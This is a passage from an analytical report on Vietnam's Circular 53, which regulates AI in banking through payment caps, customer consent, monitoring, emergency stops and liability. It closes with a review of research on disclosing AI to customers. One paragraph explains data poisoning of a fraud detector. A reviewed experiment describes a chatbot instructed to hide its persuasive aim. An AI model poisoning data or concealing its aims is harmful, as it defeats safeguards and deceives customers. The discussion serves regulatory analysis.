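The SBV kept the amounts but appears to have applied them to each day's total instead of each payment. Under the August plan, an AI system could have made ten payments of VND90 million for one person in a day, for a total of VND900 million. Under Circular 53, the first of those payments would leave only VND10 million for the rest of the day. The August plan may also have included a daily limit that journalists left out of their reports on the seminar, but on the available evidence, the final rule is much stricter. It also makes more sense as a safeguard, because a faulty or hijacked system is likely to make many payments.

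For lending, the change may have gone the other way. The August plan capped the loans that AI could approve alone at VND200 million at people's credit funds, which are small cooperative lenders, and VND400 million at other institutions. The SBV had recently used the same figures to define a small-value loan in Circular 29/2026, according to LuatVietnam's *Small-value loan ceiling raised to VND 400 million from August 24, 2026*. The SBV seems to have wanted AI to decide only small loans without a person.

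Accounts of Circular 53 give the VND50 million threshold but no upper limit. If the SBV dropped the limit, a bank could let AI alone approve a VND1 billion loan, provided the bank met the duties for high-risk systems. But the limit may just as well remain, and the newspapers, which focused more on payments, may not have reported it. A bank planning to automate large loans would first need to find out whether the limit still applies.

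The payment thresholds also have precedents. The one for single payments by individuals matches the existing biometric rule for online transactions. A press release from the State Bank of Vietnam (SBV) described a similar rule for new organisational customers, who need a biometric match or a secure electronic signature for transactions above VND50 million or a daily total above VND100 million, the same thresholds that Circular 53 sets for organisations. The SBV evidently reused amounts that it already considered large enough to need extra protection. There are no reports that it based them on a study of how often AI makes mistakes with payments of different sizes.

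### The agreement before AI may pay

AI may make automatic payments only if the bank or e-wallet has a prior agreement with the customer. As reported, this rule has no minimum amount, so it applies to systems outside the high-risk class too. According to Tuoi Tre News, the agreement must specify:

- the types of transaction that the AI may carry out;
- the limits per payment and per day;
- the period of validity;
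- the conditions for suspending the authorisation.

VnExpress also mentioned the customer's right to end the agreement. A typical agreement might cover electricity, water and internet bills of up to VND2 million each and VND5 million a day, for six months, with a pause whenever a bill is more than twice the previous one.

The bank must verify that the person signing is the account holder or a legally authorised representative. If the customer signs electronically, the bank must use biometrics and at least one other authentication method, such as a one-time code. In its press release on organisational customers, the SBV named deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice, among the tools fraudsters use. A convincing deepfake may pass a face check, but the fraudster would still need the code.

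This single check covers a long series of payments. With a limit of VND20 million a day, a signature valid for 30 days authorises up to VND600 million. A fraudster who obtained it would not need to deceive the customer again. The reports mention neither a monthly cap nor a maximum validity period, so the protection depends largely on the limits the customer and the bank choose. A short validity period and a narrow list of recipients would reduce the possible loss far more than the circular's cap does.

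It is unclear how the agreement fits with the existing biometric rule for online transactions above VND10 million. If that rule applies to every payment, the customer has to show her face each time AI pays a bill above that amount, so the payment is no longer automatic. If the check at signing replaces it, customers lose a safeguard for the payments that the SBV considers risky. The second reading is more plausible, since thresholds and caps for large automatic payments would otherwise have little use, but no official has confirmed it in the coverage.

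A customer may end the agreement at any time, and the bank must act on the request immediately. The bank must also provide tools for suspending or revoking the AI's authorisation. Suspension lets a customer who notices a strange payment stop the system while she finds out what happened, without having to sign a new agreement afterwards. The reports do not cover payments already under way when she suspends or revokes the authorisation. It is also unclear from them whether the tool has to be in the app or whether a telephone line open only during office hours would be enough.

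### Consent compared with notice

The agreement gives customers much more control than the notice duty does. A bank that uses a chatbot must disclose this from the outset, according to Le Courrier's *L’adoption de l’IA dans le secteur bancaire nécessite une surveillance stricte* (2026). The customer can then leave the conversation, but she has no say in how the bank uses the chatbot. With payments, the AI has no authority to use her account unless she agrees, and if she does, she knows the maximum amount at stake.

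Signing also leaves evidence. If a customer disputes an automatic payment, the bank should be able to produce an agreement with dates and limits. Without one, it will struggle to show that she authorised the payment. If the dispute is over notice, they may disagree about whether a line of text appeared on her screen.

Requiring consent also has weaknesses. Most customers will probably receive a standard agreement with limits that the bank has already filled in, and many will accept it without reading it. The bank may want high limits because they make the service more convenient. No report on the circular mentions a ban on making consent a condition for an account or a discount. Nor does any report mention a rule that the lowest limits must be the default, which would help customers who don't read the terms.

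As reported, the circular does not give borrowers this kind of control, since a lender does not need an applicant's agreement before AI decides on her loan. She can instead get an explanation afterwards and, if she complains, a human review. Le Courrier reported that institutions must keep the reasons and key factors behind automated decisions that affect customers' legal liability, financial obligations or access to services, but have to explain them only when a customer asks. This settles two points that other reports left open: the duty to give key factors survived from the February draft, and "access to services" should cover a refused loan.

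One reason to treat payments and loans differently is that an automatic payment takes the customer's money, while a loan decision concerns the bank's money, and the bank needs some way to assess applicants. Still, a wrong refusal can cost a small business more than a wrong bill payment of VND2 million.

### Monitoring, override and the emergency stop

Institutions must monitor high-risk systems continuously. For a payment system, this could mean software that tracks how many transfers the AI makes, how large they are and how many go to recipients the customer has never paid. If the share of transfers going to new recipients suddenly rose from 2% to 15%, the software would alert staff. The published accounts do not list any indicators, so these are only examples.

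Supervisors must be able to override the AI's decisions and use an emergency stop to shut it down or isolate it, VnExpress reported. Isolating it could mean cutting its connection to customers' accounts but leaving it running so that engineers can investigate the fault. Staff must document every intervention, according to Le Courrier. The records would later show who stopped a payment and why, and whether supervisors ever intervened.

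An employee can monitor payments continuously without approving each one. They may watch a screen that summarises thousands of payments without seeing any individually. That is enough to notice a sudden surge, but a single wrong payment would probably go undetected until the customer complained. An override may then come too late, since the money may already be in someone else's account. For payments, the conditions that make the AI pause by itself are therefore at least as important as the power to override it.

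The August plan dealt with this more directly, allowing AI to decide automatically only if the institution met conditions on model quality, risk thresholds, alert criteria, monitoring procedures and people's ability to intervene, according to Vietstock. For instance, a bank would have had to decide in advance how unusual a payment must be for the AI to stop and refer it to a person. Reports on the final text confirm the conditions on monitoring and human intervention but don't mention the others.

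After a serious incident, a bank or e-wallet must trigger the emergency stop, switch to manual operation if necessary and limit the damage. Manual operation will become harder as banks rely more on AI. Suppose a system handles 10,000 payments a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If the bank had moved those employees to other jobs, it would have too few people to process the payments after stopping the AI, and customers' bills would go unpaid.

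This is mostly a future problem. A manager at a state-owned bank told VnExpress that people still take part in payment transactions at most banks.

### Checks before use and outside suppliers

Besides requiring files and tests for each AI system, the February draft set conditions for the institution itself, according to Baker McKenzie. The institution had to have enough qualified staff, make sure that outside suppliers were competent and review its capabilities every year. Its controls had to cover the system's whole life, including updates and safe retirement. Updates matter because a system that has passed its tests may behave differently after the supplier installs a new model.

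Circular 53 still sets conditions for deployment, as its title indicates, but press reports give few details of them. The best-documented conditions concern data. Institutions must train, test and operate AI using data from clear and lawful sources, according to Le Courrier. They must also deal with inaccurate, manipulated or "poisoned" data, and prevent leaks. Poisoning means planting false examples in a model's training data. For example, a criminal group could make a series of harmless-looking transfers to teach a fraud detector to ignore a certain pattern, then use that pattern to steal.

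All of these checks are harder when an outside supplier provides the AI. The draft required institutions to secure the supply chain, arrange independent audits of outsourced systems and continuously supervise suppliers' models. A small bank that rents a credit-scoring model from a large foreign company may find this hard, because the company will often refuse to reveal how its model works.

VIFC Insight's *SBV's Draft AI Circular* (2026) argued that banks would have to negotiate new contracts that let them audit the supplier and see the model's documentation, and that require the supplier to report faults. A bank that could not get these terms would have to find another system. The article relied on summaries of the draft rather than its text, so it is weak evidence of what the SBV required. Its practical argument still holds under the final rules, because a bank that answers for a supplier's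 mistakes has good reason to want access to the supplier's records.

### Reporting incidents to the SBV

Under the February draft, the first report on a serious incident was due within 24 hours of detection and the second within five working days of resolution. The SBV could also request further reports at any time. If a bank discovered at 4 p.m. on Friday, 20 November that its AI was paying bills twice, its first report would be due by 4 p.m. on Saturday, since the deadline is set in hours, not working days. If the bank fixed the fault on Wednesday, 25 November, the second report would be due by Wednesday, 2 December.

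Neither deadline is confirmed for Circular 53. VnExpress described what institutions must do after a serious incident, but neither it nor the other accounts gave a reporting deadline. The SBV may have kept the draft's deadlines, changed them or left reporting to other regulations. A bank that plans to report within 24 hours is unlikely to be late in any of these cases.

The definition of a serious incident could matter more than the 24-hour deadline for reporting one. VIFC Insight noted in June that the draft, as summarised, did not make clear whether a loss of accuracy would count or only a failure that affected customers. Double payments to thousands of people are plainly serious, but a scoring model that slowly gets worse and wrongly refuses a few more applicants each week is harder to classify, although it may do more harm in the end. It is also hard to say when a bank has detected such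 a problem. If the 24 hours begin only once the bank has confirmed the fault, a slow investigation delays the report.

### Who is liable

Institutions remain legally accountable to customers for decisions that AI makes or supports, if they rely on those decisions to provide services. Under Circular 53, they may not refuse or reduce their responsibility by pointing to an AI system's technical characteristics, its autonomy or results from a third party, Tuoi Tre News reported. The rule covers legal responsibility, management responsibility and compensation, except where the law provides otherwise.

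In practice, this removes a bank's most likely excuses. Suppose the AI pays a customer's VND1.5 million electricity bill twice. The bank cannot reply that the system acted on its own, that nobody can explain why the model did it, or that a supplier's software misread the bill. It has to deal with the customer's claim and can then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract. The customer does not have to find out which company caused the error, which she could rarely do.

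The rule would also cover a loan officer's refusal based on a wrong score, even if the bank successfully argued that it owed the applicant no human review because the decision was not automated.

Banks can still make some arguments against liability. Suppose the AI pays a genuine internet bill that the customer was planning to dispute with the company. If the amount was within her limits and the agreement covered internet bills, the bank could argue that she had authorised the payment, without relying on the AI's autonomy. Many disputes will probably depend on the wording of the agreement, so a vague description of the permitted transactions is a risk for the customer. Exceptions in other laws may also help banks. For instance, general civil law can excuse a party when the damage was entirely the injured person's own fault.

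The rule also does not determine how much compensation a customer receives. The loss from a double payment is easy to calculate. But if the bank wrongly refused a shop owner a loan, she would have to show what the refusal cost her, perhaps the profit on stock she could not buy before Tết. That is difficult to prove, and a small loss may not be worth a lawsuit. A successful complaint to the bank would get her a loan, but not necessarily compensation for the delay.

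The reported wording also leaves a gap for AI that customers bring themselves. A customer might give an independent AI assistant access to her banking app, and it might send money to the wrong person. On a natural reading, the liability rule, the caps and the agreement would seem not to apply, because the bank did not rely on that assistant to provide its service.

No report on Circular 53 mentions penalties, but banks that breach it could still face them. In Vietnam the government sets administrative fines by decree, so an SBV circular would not normally include them. It remains unclear which fines apply to a breach, such as letting an AI exceed the daily cap, and how high they are. The authorities can also suspend harmful older systems under the AI Law, and a bank that has automated its payments could lose more money from a month's suspension than from a fine.

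## How Vietnamese banks use AI and how they have met the rules

Vietnamese banks use AI mainly to answer questions, check identities, assess borrowers and look for fraud. They rarely let it move money on its own. An executive at a state-owned bank told VnExpress that people still took part in payments at most banks, and that people checked loan approvals at the executive's own bank. Most customers therefore cannot yet get the service covered by Circular 53's payment limits, but many banks already run chatbots that fall under the notice duty.

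In most cases the person who takes part is presumably the customer, who enters the amount and confirms it before ordinary software completes the transfer. The executive cannot have meant that employees check every payment. SBV Deputy Governor Phạm Tiến Dũng said in October that Vietnam's banking system handles about 100 million payments a day, worth around VND1.2 quadrillion ($45 billion), according to Viet Nam News' *Customer trust, resilience shaping the future of banks in AI era* (2026). Spending even ten seconds on each payment would require about 35,000 employees working eight-hour shifts.

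Almost all the available figures come from the SBV, banks, their trade association or suppliers. Many come from speeches at industry events, where speakers have good reason to present AI as a success. The figures usually cover a bank's total business or savings, so they are little help in judging how many customers deal with AI or how often it makes mistakes.

### Fraud detection

The clearest description of a named bank using AI concerns TPBank, a private commercial bank. Its chief executive, Nguyễn Hưng, told a forum in May that the bank processes 5–7 million transactions a day, according to Vietstock's *Banks must build trust as AI transforms finance, forum told* (2026). He said staff could not cope with this volume without AI to flag risks and filter out suspicious transactions.

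His figure covers all of the bank's transactions, so it does not show how many the AI flags or how often it is wrong. For illustration, if a system flagged one in every thousand of 6 million daily transactions, it would raise 6,000 alerts a day, and if nine in ten were false alarms, 5,400 of the flagged transactions would be genuine. A bank would need to know its own rates to judge whether its system treats customers fairly.

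Hưng also said banks want machines to act quickly because stolen money usually leaves an account just 40–45 seconds after arriving. Within minutes, it can pass through dozens of banks before the thieves convert it into digital assets or withdraw it as cash. An employee can hardly investigate an alert in that time, so to stop the money, a bank needs software that can hold a payment first and let a person examine it afterwards. Blocking payments is probably where banks have most reason to let AI act alone, although Hưng did not say whether TPBank's system does so.

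At the same forum, Dũng said that the SBV would introduce rules on responsible AI, particularly for approving transactions, making lending decisions and suspending transactions. The reported tests for high-risk systems in Circular 53 cover automatic payments and loans, but not suspensions. If AI wrongly blocks a payment, the customer would have to rely on the general rights to an explanation and a human review, which could come too late for an urgent payment such as a deposit on a flat.

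Hoàng Minh Tiến of the SBV told Việt Nam News that these systems compare a transaction's time, location and frequency, among other data, with the customer's usual behaviour to assess whether the account holder initiated it. For example, a customer who normally sends small amounts during the day might trigger a warning by making five large transfers at 3 a.m. from another city. This unusual pattern does not prove fraud, because the customer might be travelling and paying for an emergency.

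The SBV's own System for Intelligent Monitoring and Oversight (SIMO) identifies accounts with signs of fraud so that banks can warn customers before they send money to those accounts. Tiến said that by July 2026 more than 4.6 million customers had received alerts, and more than 1.5 million of them had then suspended or cancelled transactions worth nearly VND5.2 trillion. That is about one in three of the customers alerted, and an average of about VND3.5 million for each customer who acted. Tiến did not describe SIMO as AI, so these results are not evidence of how well AI works.

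A slightly later count raises doubts about that share. Viet Nam News' *Governor urges banks not to trade safety for digital transformation growth* (2026) reported that, up to 6 August, 1.6 million customers had stopped transactions worth over VND5.5 trillion after warnings about 4.9 million suspicious *accounts and e-wallets*. If the 4.9 million figure counts accounts, we cannot calculate the share of customers who stopped, because one fraudulent account may trigger warnings to hundreds of people. We also cannot tell from either count how many of the stopped payments were fraudulent. The figures do indicate that a warning at the moment of payment can change what many customers do. But such a warning gives customers a specific reason to stop, unlike a notice that "you are talking to AI".

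### Identity checks, loans and chatbots

By 31 July, banks had completed biometric verification for more than 167.8 million individual customer records and 2.78 million records of organisations, according to the SBV's figures in Viet Nam News. They used chip-based identity cards or VNeID, the government's identity app. Vietnam has about 100 million people, so the total must include many who bank with more than one institution. The SBV did not separate remote checks from those in branches, so the total is not a count of eKYC customers. It also did not say how many checks used AI to compare faces.

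AI plays a supporting role in lending, according to Tiến. It analyses data and recommends credit limits for groups of customers, which helps a bank's departments make decisions. This matches the state-owned bank executive's account of loan approvals. Whether human review covers decisions that AI only supported is still unresolved, and the answer could therefore affect many of today's borrowers.

Figures from MISA, a Vietnamese software company, suggest how quickly data-based lending can grow. Its platform, MISA Lending, passes businesses' accounting records, invoices and cash-flow data to lenders. MISA's deputy general director, Nguyễn Thị Ngoan, told Viet Nam News that the platform was connected with 16 banks and served around 400,000 businesses and household enterprises. It had arranged credit limits of VND23.86 trillion and disbursements of VND40.09 trillion. Disbursements can exceed limits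 because a business may borrow, repay and borrow again. Businesses can apply in five minutes and get approval within a day, without collateral.

Ngoan gave a success rate of 36.2%. If this is the share of applications that lenders approve, almost two-thirds fail. She did not say whether AI or bank staff make the decisions. If staff use ordinary software to refuse an application, Circular 53 may not apply.

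The notice duty applies most clearly to chatbots, but their use is hard to quantify. Tiến said that many banks had introduced AI chatbots to help customers look up information, but he did not give the number of banks, users or questions answered. He counted chatbots among banks' internal operations, even though customers use them directly. The SBV's rules require a notice for that contact, so the label "internal" probably reflects how banks organise their work and has no legal meaning.

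The position of e-wallets is even less clear. The payment platform MoMo co-organised the May forum, but Vietstock's account of it includes no figures on MoMo's use of AI.

Đào Minh Tú, the general secretary of the Vietnam Banks Association, made the broadest claim about results. He told a conference on 22 October that AI applications had enabled many banks to cut operating costs by 20–40%, Viet Nam News reported. He did not name the banks or say which costs he meant. A 40% fall in a whole bank's operating costs would be extraordinary, so the range more plausibly refers to particular processes. TPBank's handling of police requests shows how such savings can arise. Hưng said that banks receive hundreds of these requests a day, and that five to seven employees handling them by hand used to fall behind. AI now reads the documents, checks balances and writes reports within minutes.

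Other evidence suggests that adoption is less advanced than conference speeches imply. In March 2025, Phạm, Hà and Trần wrote in *Thực trạng, xu thế phát triển AI trong lĩnh vực tài chính* that Vietnamese banks' use of AI was at an early stage, with wider uses still on trial. They work at the training and research institute of BIDV, a large state-owned bank, so they had little reason to understate what banks were doing. Their paper is more than a year old, and AI has improved greatly since. Still, Le Courrier reported that Vietcombank, another large state-owned bank, launched its One Data Platform only in August 2026, partly to prepare for AI applications.

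### The SBV's reasons for regulating

At the August seminar, Tiến named four areas of risk: information security, model integrity, data handling and accountability for decisions, according to Vietstock. The SBV also wanted to manage the effects of rapid adoption, ensure fair treatment and protect vulnerable groups, as DTiNews' *State Bank of Vietnam tightens rules on AI in banking* reported in March. In the accounts of the seminar, officials gave no example of a Vietnamese bank's AI that had leaked data, misinformed a customer or unfairly refused a loan. The public case for the rules rests more on foreseeable harm than on documented Vietnamese incidents, though such incidents may have occurred, since banks have little reason to publicise their failures.

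Fraud is the best-documented danger, but it mostly comes from outside the banks. Tiến said banks use AI to analyse authentication data and detect criminals who impersonate customers with deepfakes. The SIMO figures show that suspected fraud is widespread, but not how much of it involves AI. Telling customers about a bank's own chatbot does not stop criminals from using cloned voices, because criminals will not disclose that they are using AI.

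The risk of wrong answers, which VietnamPlus reported as a regulatory concern in February, relates more closely to the notice duty. Hưng, whose bank relies on AI, also warned that it can invent convincing but entirely false stories. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a one-year deposit pays 7% when the real rate is 5%. On VND100 million, she would expect VND2 million more than she will get. A notice would not correct the answer, and the circular's liability rule might not help her, because an answer to a question may not count as a decision.

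Tú said that when records are fragmented, inconsistent or of unknown origin, a model reproduces and amplifies the errors, which can bias its results and infringe customers' rights. He cited international experts and practical experience, but no Vietnamese study. *Khung quản lý rủi ro trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a paper in the Banking Academy's journal, also identifies fairness, transparency and explainability as challenges for AI in finance. The journal accepted the paper in November 2025, so Vietnamese researchers had raised these concerns before the SBV released its draft.

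This risk may grow because SBV Governor Phạm Đức Ấn urged banks in August to use data to improve credit assessment, particularly for small businesses, household enterprises, workers and rural communities. Many people in these groups have short or incomplete credit records. More data could help a reliable borrower who has never had a bank loan, but a model could also treat missing records as a sign of high risk. Monitoring refusals among these groups would show whether better access for some applicants comes with unfair treatment of others.

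Phạm and colleagues noted that outsourcing AI to foreign technology companies was very costly for Vietnamese banks. A bank that cannot afford to build its own model may also be unable to afford a supplier that offers full documentation and audits. It might then choose a cheaper system that it understands less well, though it remains responsible to customers for the results.

### How the industry responded

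There appear to be no published comments on the February draft from individual banks, the Vietnam Banks Association or the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which represents businesses, and no published replies from the SBV. Institutions may have commented privately, which could explain some of the changes between the draft and the final text, so the lack of public comments is only weak evidence that banks agreed with the rules. The SBV's positions on innovation, costs, definitions and readiness come from general speeches and the rules themselves, not from direct answers to objections.

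The state-owned bank executive came closest to criticising the rules' effect on innovation. The executive expected AI to play a larger part in customers' transactions soon, once banks were ready and the rules were more relaxed. VnExpress reported this right after mentioning the existing biometric rule for online transactions, so the executive may have had that rule in mind as much as Circular 53. The executive also assumed that the rules would loosen, which the State Bank of Vietnam (SBV) has not promised. In July the governor said that innovation had to come with compliance, control and accountability, according to the SBV. In August he added that banks should not adopt AI just because it was fashionable.

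In public, the banks' association supported stronger governance. Tú argued in August that banks were competing on data quality, governance and customers' trust more than on algorithms or technology budgets. He also said, without giving a source, that poor data governance wasted an average of 30% of an organisation's working time. The argument is that some of the work the rules require would save at least as much time as it takes. That is plausible for cleaning up customer records, which staff use every day, but less convincing for audits and classification files, which a bank may need mainly to satisfy the regulator.

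Lawyers mostly explained the draft rather than criticizing it, and Baker McKenzie raised no objections. VIFC Insight was more critical in June, raising concerns about supplier contracts and the unclear meaning of a "serious incident". The SBV reportedly did not relax banks' responsibility for suppliers' AI in the final rules, so the contract problem remains. It is unconfirmed whether the SBV clarified the definition.

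The SBV gave some help with another question of definition, how to classify a system, by setting fixed amounts for payments and loans. These are easier to apply than a general test of "considerable harm". Vietstock reported in August that the Ministry of Science and Technology would also develop classification tools. These would be most useful to small institutions without their own AI specialists, but less useful if they came out after banks had classified their systems.

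Banks had little time to prepare new systems for the rules. On 8 October, the day news of the circular broke, Dân trí's *Bùng nổ ứng dụng AI, các ngân hàng gấp rút dựng rào* (2026) described large banks as hurrying to build safeguards for AI. Two weeks later, 24 days before the SBV's rules on AI took effect, Dũng urged banks to study them and apply them rigorously. He did not mention any extra time. The draft would have given systems already in use until September 2027, according to DTiNews. If Tuoi Tre News is correct that the deadline is March 2027, the SBV shortened this period late in the drafting.

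By 5 December the circular had been in force for less than three weeks. A bank could add a notice to its chatbot in that time, but a disputed loan probably could not go through a complaint and a human review, and the SBV probably could not inspect many institutions. The first useful evidence on compliance will come from whether banks can produce the required agreements, records and explanations when a customer or an inspector asks.

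## Experiments and surveys on telling people they are dealing with AI

Circular 53 is too new for anyone to have measured how its notices affect Vietnamese bank customers. The best evidence comes from experiments elsewhere, most of them on sales calls and online chats. Researchers have measured whether people buy, whether they trust the company, and whether they make better decisions or catch more mistakes. Only the last of these directly concerns customer protection. If a notice halved a bank's loan sales, customers could be better or worse off, depending on whether the loans suited them.

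### The sales calls of 2019

The largest reported effect comes from a field experiment, which tests real customers during ordinary business. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in Asia to a sales call from a person or a chatbot. All callers kept to a tight script. In a student's report on the experiment's data, *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*, Sisodiya (2025) writes that the callers offered a promotional renewal, apparently of a loan, that expired after 24 hours.

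The experiment had six groups. One spoke to proficient sales staff and one to inexperienced staff. The other four spoke to a chatbot, which identified itself before the conversation, after the conversation, after the customer had decided, or not at all.

When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as the proficient staff and four times as much as the inexperienced staff. When it told them before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. For example, if 20 in every 100 customers had bought without being told, about four would have bought after being told. Customers who knew also kept their calls much shorter. The fall in purchases was smaller when the chatbot identified itself late, and among customers who had used AI before.

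Customers were randomly chosen to hear the notice, so the notice must have caused the fall. The researchers measured purchases, call length and customers' impressions of the caller, none of which shows whether the fall hurt customers or whether a borrower was better off a year later. A customer who turned down a costly loan she did not need gained from hearing the notice.

Late disclosure may help a seller, but the customer gets the information too late to use it. Vietnamese banks would also not be allowed to wait if, as Le Courrier reported, they must disclose a chatbot from the outset.

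The 80% figure dates from 2019, when few people had held a long conversation with a capable machine and a customer who heard the word "chatbot" probably thought of a clumsy phone menu. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, which suggests that the effect would be smaller today, though the finding does not show by how much.

### Prejudice or good judgment

Luo and colleagues attributed the fall to a bias against machines. Customers rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it had identified itself. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo pointed to films like *The Terminator* as a sign that people have always been wary of robots. The evidence for such a bias is strong. Sisodiya reported that the researchers also analysed recordings of the calls and found that, when the chatbot did not identify itself, it was as knowledgeable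 and empathetic as proficient staff. The chatbot did not get worse when it identified itself, so the change was in what customers believed.

But a caller can show knowledge and empathy on a scripted sales call without offering a product that suits the customer. Customers can also have sensible reasons to treat a machine differently. A company can have a chatbot call thousands of people for almost nothing, so the call is a weaker sign that someone picked the offer for that customer. A machine may also be unable to make exceptions or be held to its promises. And many people find it hard to hang up on a person. If politeness was keeping them on the line, learning that the caller was a machine made it easier to refuse an offer they had never wanted. The short, curt calls fit this explanation as well as they fit prejudice.

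Other experiments show that AI can do worse at such calls for reasons other than a label. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans and found AI substantially less effective than human callers at getting them to repay. Handing the case to a person six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. A year later, though, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late amount, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The study compared AI with human callers, so it does not isolate the effect of telling borrowers that the caller is AI. The AI's arguments may have been weak, or borrowers may have felt less bound by a promise to a machine.

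*Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a voice agent that its developers had scored against human sellers on 22 criteria. The judges were not told which was which. The agent came close to the humans in the routine parts of a call but was less persuasive. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that the gap came from how the agent argued rather than from judges marking it down for being a machine.

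People can also lose out by refusing to deal with an AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that job applicants interviewed by AI voice agents were 12% more likely to receive an offer, with no loss of productivity among those hired. The AI interviews were more consistent and drew out more useful information. An applicant who hung up when told the interviewer was an AI would have given up a better chance of a job.

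The fall seen in the 2019 calls shows that customers acted on what they believed about the caller, but only data on how the loans turned out could show whether they were wrong to do so. Without such data, it would be a mistake for a bank to cite the figure as proof that notices harm customers, or for a consumer group to cite it as proof that notices protect them.

### Later field experiments

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a more recent test with real users, found a far smaller effect. The researchers worked with YunYou Freight, a large Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. Its voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers, who were randomly assigned to hear different versions of the call. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot identified itself at the start.

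The 11% figure measures responses and the 80% figure measures purchases, so they do not show that aversion to machines shrank by seven-eighths. The drivers also had more to gain from staying on the line, since a call from the dispatcher could mean paid work. In that respect, they were somewhat more like bank customers with a question than the people who received an unrequested loan offer were.

The researchers also gave the chatbot human speech habits, such as "um" and other fillers. This raised the chance of a response by more than 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%. Results improved even when the chatbot also identified itself. The rules, as reported, apparently allow a Vietnamese bank to do the same. But drivers also disclosed more information to the humanlike version, and a bank customer who forgets the notice while listening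 to natural speech may reveal more than she intended.

The article appeared in 2026, but its journal reference number dates from 2022, so the chatbot probably predates current language models. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a test of a newer system in *Justification for AI Use*. An agent based on a large language model phones people to arrange appointments for a technology company, and some of them hear an extra sentence explaining why the company uses AI for the call. The registration contains the design but no results. There appears to be no published field experiment in which a bank using a current model told some service customers, but not others, that they were dealing with AI.

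### Trust in people and companies that disclose

Experiments on trust have given more consistent results than those on sales, and the results have generally been worse for those who disclose. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged a person or an organisation that did or did not disclose using AI. Disclosure reduced trust in all 13. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to a University of Arizona news release, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading. Clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI fell by 20%, and investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when advertisements disclosed AI use.

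The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a bank cannot expect customers to overlook a notice just because the SBV requires it.

Most of these experiments concern a person who uses AI as a tool, which limits what we can learn from them about chatbots. Students expect a professor to read their essays, so they may feel cheated when a machine does it. In the research for *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, participants saw someone who disclosed AI use as less typical of their role, less committed and less authentic. Few customers expect commitment from a chatbot that gives opening hours. The results transfer better to a relationship manager who sends clients AI-written investment letters, or to a bank's AI-made advertisements, which the February draft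 would have required the bank to label.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. A company that cares only about its reputation may still do better by staying silent if exposure is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust in a bank by 18 points and exposure by a journalist lowers it by 30. Silence then loses the bank less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. Some banks might therefore not give notice voluntarily, even if customers punish concealment more harshly than disclosure.

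At least one experiment with service chatbots fully supports disclosure. In the two laboratory studies reported in *Chatbots in Disguise*, participants dealt with a food delivery platform's complaints agent. One group believed the agent was a chatbot, another that it ran on ChatGPT and a third that it was human, while a fourth was told nothing. Only the fourth group was less satisfied, and only that group adjusted its behaviour strategically to get a better result. A complaint about a late meal is not a dispute over money, but it resembles a call to a bank's service line more closely than a professor's grading does.

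Lower trust is not necessarily bad for the customer either. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, a customer who believes everything it says trusts it too much, and a notice that makes her check the important answers helps her. If the chatbot is wrong only once in 1,000 answers, the same notice may send her to queue at a branch unnecessarily. Experiments that measure only trust cannot show whether lowering it helps or harms customers.

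### When people already know

The strongest recent test of a notice found that it had almost no effect. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a current model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the direction to hide this aim.

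| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| Notice that it was AI | 13.1 points |
| Notice that it was AI, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The researchers decided in advance to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as practically none, and their data ruled out anything larger for the plain notice. This is more informative than failing to find an effect, which can happen when a sample is too small. The notice also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulated they felt.

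Of those who saw only the plain notice, 97.8% remembered it, so few had overlooked it. Even without a notice, people knew they were talking to an AI. When asked afterwards what they had been talking to, 98–99% of every group, including those who had seen no notice, said it was an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the group without a notice wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Customers' assumptions probably explain much of the difference from the 2019 result. A person who gets a sales call in a natural voice may assume the caller is human until the notice corrects them. Someone typing into a chat window in 2026 usually doesn't assume that. If so, a notice's effect depends mainly on how many customers would otherwise have thought they were dealing with a human.

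Participants could not have guessed the chatbot's instructions, and revealing them halved its influence. People argued back more in their heads, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not determine which part of the disclosure caused the effect, because all of it appeared on one card. They also tested political opinions chosen for being easy to shift, so the size of the effect may not hold for deposits or insurance. The experiment could not capture people who would have closed the window on reading the card, because participants had to chat for at least two rounds.

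### Whether customers make better decisions

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used an investment task with a right answer, which researchers need to measure whether a notice improves decisions. Participants first chose how much to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that followed the same invented index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

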